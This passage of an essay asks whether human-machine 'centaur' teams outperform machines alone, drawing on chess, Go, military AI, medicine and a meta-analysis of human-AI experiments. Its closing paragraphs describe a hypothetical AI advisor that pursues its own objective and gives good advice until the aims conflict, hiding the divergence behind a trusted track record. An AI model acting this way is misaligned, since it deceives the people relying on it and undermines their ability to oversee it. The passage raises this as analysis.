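Work's own plans were more careful than these slogans. In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, Work (2015) described human-machine collaboration as part of a hypothesis and expected to spend $12–15 billion on wargames, experiments and demonstrations to test it. He accepted that some defences have to react faster than people can, but held that only humans should decide when to use lethal force, a principle that doesn't depend on chess results. He also argued for keeping people involved because algorithms rely on old data while an enemy keeps changing strategy. This is a better argument than one based on chess, where the rules never change.

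### Machines that direct people

Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, reply that the minotaur is a better metaphor than Scharre's centaur. A centaur has a human head on a horse's body, whereas a minotaur has a bull's head on a human body. They expect that in many military teams, a machine will choose the goals and people will carry them out.

Their main reason is that machines are better at planning than at handling objects. Robots still struggle with mud, rubble and loading ammunition, while software can already identify and rank many kinds of target. This difference isn't visible in chess, because moving the pieces takes no skill, but it is clear in Amazon's warehouses. An algorithm there places goods to shorten the next collection, so workers need a handheld device to find them.

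A machine's advice can, over time, take on the force of an order even if nobody puts the machine in command. Suppose software advises a soldier on which people and objects are threats. It combines data from many sensors and is usually right, so a soldier who overrules it endangers everyone nearby. Overriding a modern chess engine is a bad bet for the same reason, though only game points are at stake.

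Sparrow and Henschke also rely on automation bias, people's tendency to go along with a machine that has usually been reliable. They suspect that this bias has already turned some supposed centaurs into minotaurs. Their example is a US gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and shells. Scharre had held it up as a model because a person must authorise each engagement, but they argue that the machine is in charge if the operator is unlikely ever to refuse.

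How often people refuse a machine's advice is a poor measure of whether their veto is worth having, though. A Go player who accepted every KataGo move except during a ring attack would rarely use the veto but would still benefit from it. A veto is useless only if the operator would also miss the rare error. The clinicians who held on to wrong diagnoses show that people don't always defer too much. But they had committed to a diagnosis before seeing the machine's answer, and a soldier under fire often won't have reached a judgment first. The forum post *When Human in the Loop Isn’t the Same as Human Control* summarises an argument by the scholar James Johnson that frightened people with little time treat a machine's output like an instrument reading, which they may check but don't question.

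By 2023 Scharre had given up the argument from chess. In the U.S. Army War College's *AI* (2023), a podcast debate with Sparrow, he said that engines were now so good that the human "just gets in the way". He asked instead whether there are tasks that machines should not do even if they can do them well. The centaur metaphor is still in use, although the chess evidence that inspired it no longer holds. Phillips-Levine, Kanaan and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Human, Strong Force*, proposed applying Kasparov's advanced chess to military AI. Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, still uses "centaur warfighting" for teams that combine machine precision with human situational awareness.

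### Whether more time would help

In the Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs*, three members of the US Army War College's staff write that the human adds nothing in centaur chess when players have 30 to 60 seconds a move. They accept that machines may come to lead in fast tactical fighting, but want people to lead at the strategic level, where decisions take longer.

Correspondence chess is a fairly direct test of the argument about time, and it counts against it. Players have days for each move, but so do their engines, and the human contribution is almost never visible in the results. The case for human strategists has to rest on other reasons, and Modern War Institute does offer some, including moral judgement and thinking about how a war should end.

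Review time may matter more when a person can check facts that the machine doesn't have. Modern War Institute describes an Israeli system called Lavender that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to a militant group. Analysts spent an average of 20 seconds on each person it selected, and often confirmed only that the target was a man. Israel's military has disputed reports that it uses AI to identify militants. If the description is right and the analysts had other sources to consult, a longer review could have caught errors.

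Speed also creates pressure to remove people. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre worried that a military that makes fast but poor automated decisions could force its rivals to automate too. He compared the danger to stock-market flash crashes, in which trading algorithms react to one another faster than people can step in. No one can halt a war the way exchanges can halt trading. He still thought keeping humans in control probably had value, even if AI became better at the thinking.

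His example was Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov knew the system was new and might not work. He also thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars detected nothing. He put the odds of a real attack at about even and correctly reported a malfunction.

This is a real "broken leg" case, because Petrov knew things that the warning system didn't account for. The stakes also favoured an override. If retaliating against a false alarm would be nine times as bad as failing to respond to a real attack, then by the break-even formula an officer should treat the alarm as false whenever the chance of a false alarm is above 10%. However, Petrov is famous because he was right, and one success doesn't show how often other officers in his position would be right. The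 interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that a modern language model could be given the same background knowledge and trained to be cautious. If so, Petrov's advantage was his information, and a better-informed machine could match it.

### A centaur phase in software

People have also applied the comparison to office work. In a 2026 interview on the New York Times podcast Interesting Times, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said, "We're already in our centaur phase for software", but warned that it "may be very brief". *Nothing to Check* (2026), an investor's essay that quotes him, examines what determines how long such a phase lasts.

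According to the essay, how long human-machine teams last depends on whether people can spell out and check the machine's work. On this account, centaurs lasted about twenty years in chess because grandmasters could explain why a move was good, and hardly any time in Go because the strongest players rely on intuition. Neither the twenty-year figure nor the explanation fits the record very well. Chess centaurs had a probable advantage in 2005–08 and a doubtful one in 2014, which is well short of twenty years. Strong engines' quiet moves are also nearly as hard to verify in chess as in Go.

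A simpler explanation is how quickly the machine overtakes the person. Chess engines took about a decade to go from rough equality with the world champion to a commanding lead, while Go programs took little more than a year. If that speed is what matters, Amodei's guess about software depends mainly on how fast AI systems improve and how much of an engineer's job is deciding what the software should do.

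The end of a centaur phase, in which a human and a machine together outperform the machine alone, wouldn't necessarily mean the end of the job. Professional chess players kept their careers after engines surpassed them because people want to watch humans play. Chess may therefore give too optimistic a picture of work such as accounting, where few customers care whether a human does it.

### Experiments from many fields

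A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone covers 370 measured effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

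The result depended heavily on which partner was better alone. The combination beat both partners by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

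Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. That would fit the disagreement calculation, in which a person who is usually right can safely overrule a weaker partner. In chess teams with a superhuman engine, the human is always the weaker partner. The experiments with stronger AI also used different tasks, so the comparison doesn't prove a cause. Picking the better partner after seeing the scores also makes the baseline slightly too high, since luck helps decide which one looks better, but this probably explains only a small part of the half-standard-deviation gap.

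Newer evidence is mostly consistent with this. In the same group's 2026 update, human-AI combinations again did worse on average than the better partner alone. The seven medical studies also fit the pattern, since the team beat both partners only where the clinicians were better than the AI.

The kind of task may matter too. In the 2024 analysis, combinations showed losses on decisions but a gain of 0.19 standard deviations on creative tasks, such as producing text or images. That gain was not distinguishable from zero, and only about a tenth of the effects came from creative tasks. The experiments also predate today's language models. Chess research won't fill that gap soon, because none of the 28 language-model studies that Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped measured synergy.

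The meta-analysis supports the lesson from chess across a much wider range of tasks. But most of its experiments resemble games in that the researchers chose the goal in advance and scored every answer against it. These experiments therefore could not detect a human contribution that the score leaves out.

### What games leave out

A chess engine has all the information that matters to the position, but a program working from a medical record may lack something the doctor knows, such as that the patient has stopped taking a medicine. This favours letting people override the program, but only when they do have extra information. Hidden information alone doesn't preserve people's advantage, since programs also beat leading players at poker and at Dota 2, a computer game of incomplete information. According to War on the Rocks, the Dota 2 programs had the same information and units as the human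 players.

Games also give fast, clear feedback, which lets engines learn from millions of attempts. Sparrow and Henschke think machines would already direct military operations better than people if war only involved moving units on a screen. Machines are held back by the difficulty of simulating weapons, terrain and people accurately. Slow feedback and changing conditions should therefore make the machine's lead over people smaller than in chess, which strengthens the case for overrides.

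The same lack of feedback makes it harder to learn when to override. It takes about 100 cases to distinguish a person whose overrides are right 60% of the time from one who is guessing. A chess player can check that many with a stronger engine in an afternoon, but a general may not face 100 comparable decisions in a career. The lack of feedback also makes strange advice harder to handle. *AlphaGo's Move 37*, a book chapter on military AI, observes that ethical debate has concentrated on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. A machine that only advises can still give a commander a recommendation as strange as move 37. Chess players can trust such a move because of the engine's track record, but no military system has a comparable record in war.

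The goal is often open to question outside games. Suppose one treatment gives a patient a 70% chance of surviving five years and another gives 65%, but the first means months in hospital. A program designed to maximise survival will recommend the first. A doctor who knows that the patient would rather be at home may rightly choose the second, even though this override lowers the chance of survival by five percentage points. The override would have been unnecessary if someone had told the program what the patient wanted, but a person would still have had to supply that goal. But people can also defend a bad override by appealing to goals that nobody measured.

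Legal responsibility is another reason to keep a person in charge, even if that person doesn't improve the decisions. Sparrow and Henschke imagine parents who want to know whom to blame for their child's death after a machine sent the child into battle. They expect the law to hold a human further up the chain of command responsible. US policy is already similar. War Room quotes Kathleen Hicks, a former deputy defense secretary, as saying, "There is always a human responsible for the use of force."

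Responsibility differs from control, however, because a commander can answer for a strike without having had any real chance to stop it. Governments disagree about which to require. At United Nations talks in Geneva that ended in March 2026, several states wanted binding rules demanding "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that the United States refused to accept such fixed thresholds. Responsibility also affects how people use a veto. They will defer too much if they expect more blame for overruling the machine than for following it, and override too much if they expect the opposite.

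The last difference is the most serious for anyone who would simply defer to the machine. Stockfish is built to win the game, which is also what its user wants. Suppose instead that a machine finds the best action for its own objective 99% of the time, but that action is bad for the user in 20% of decisions. Its advice then serves the user only about 79% of the time, so a much less skilled person who is right 85% of the time would do better alone.

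Greater skill doesn't fix this. If the machine's aim differs from the user's, an odd-looking choice may have hidden strengths that serve the machine's aim instead. The user can't tell which recommendations are harmful, so overriding individual ones may not help much, and it may be safer not to hand over the decision at all. A good track record is also weaker protection than it is in chess, because the machine may serve its own aim best by giving good advice until a decision arrives where the two aims conflict.
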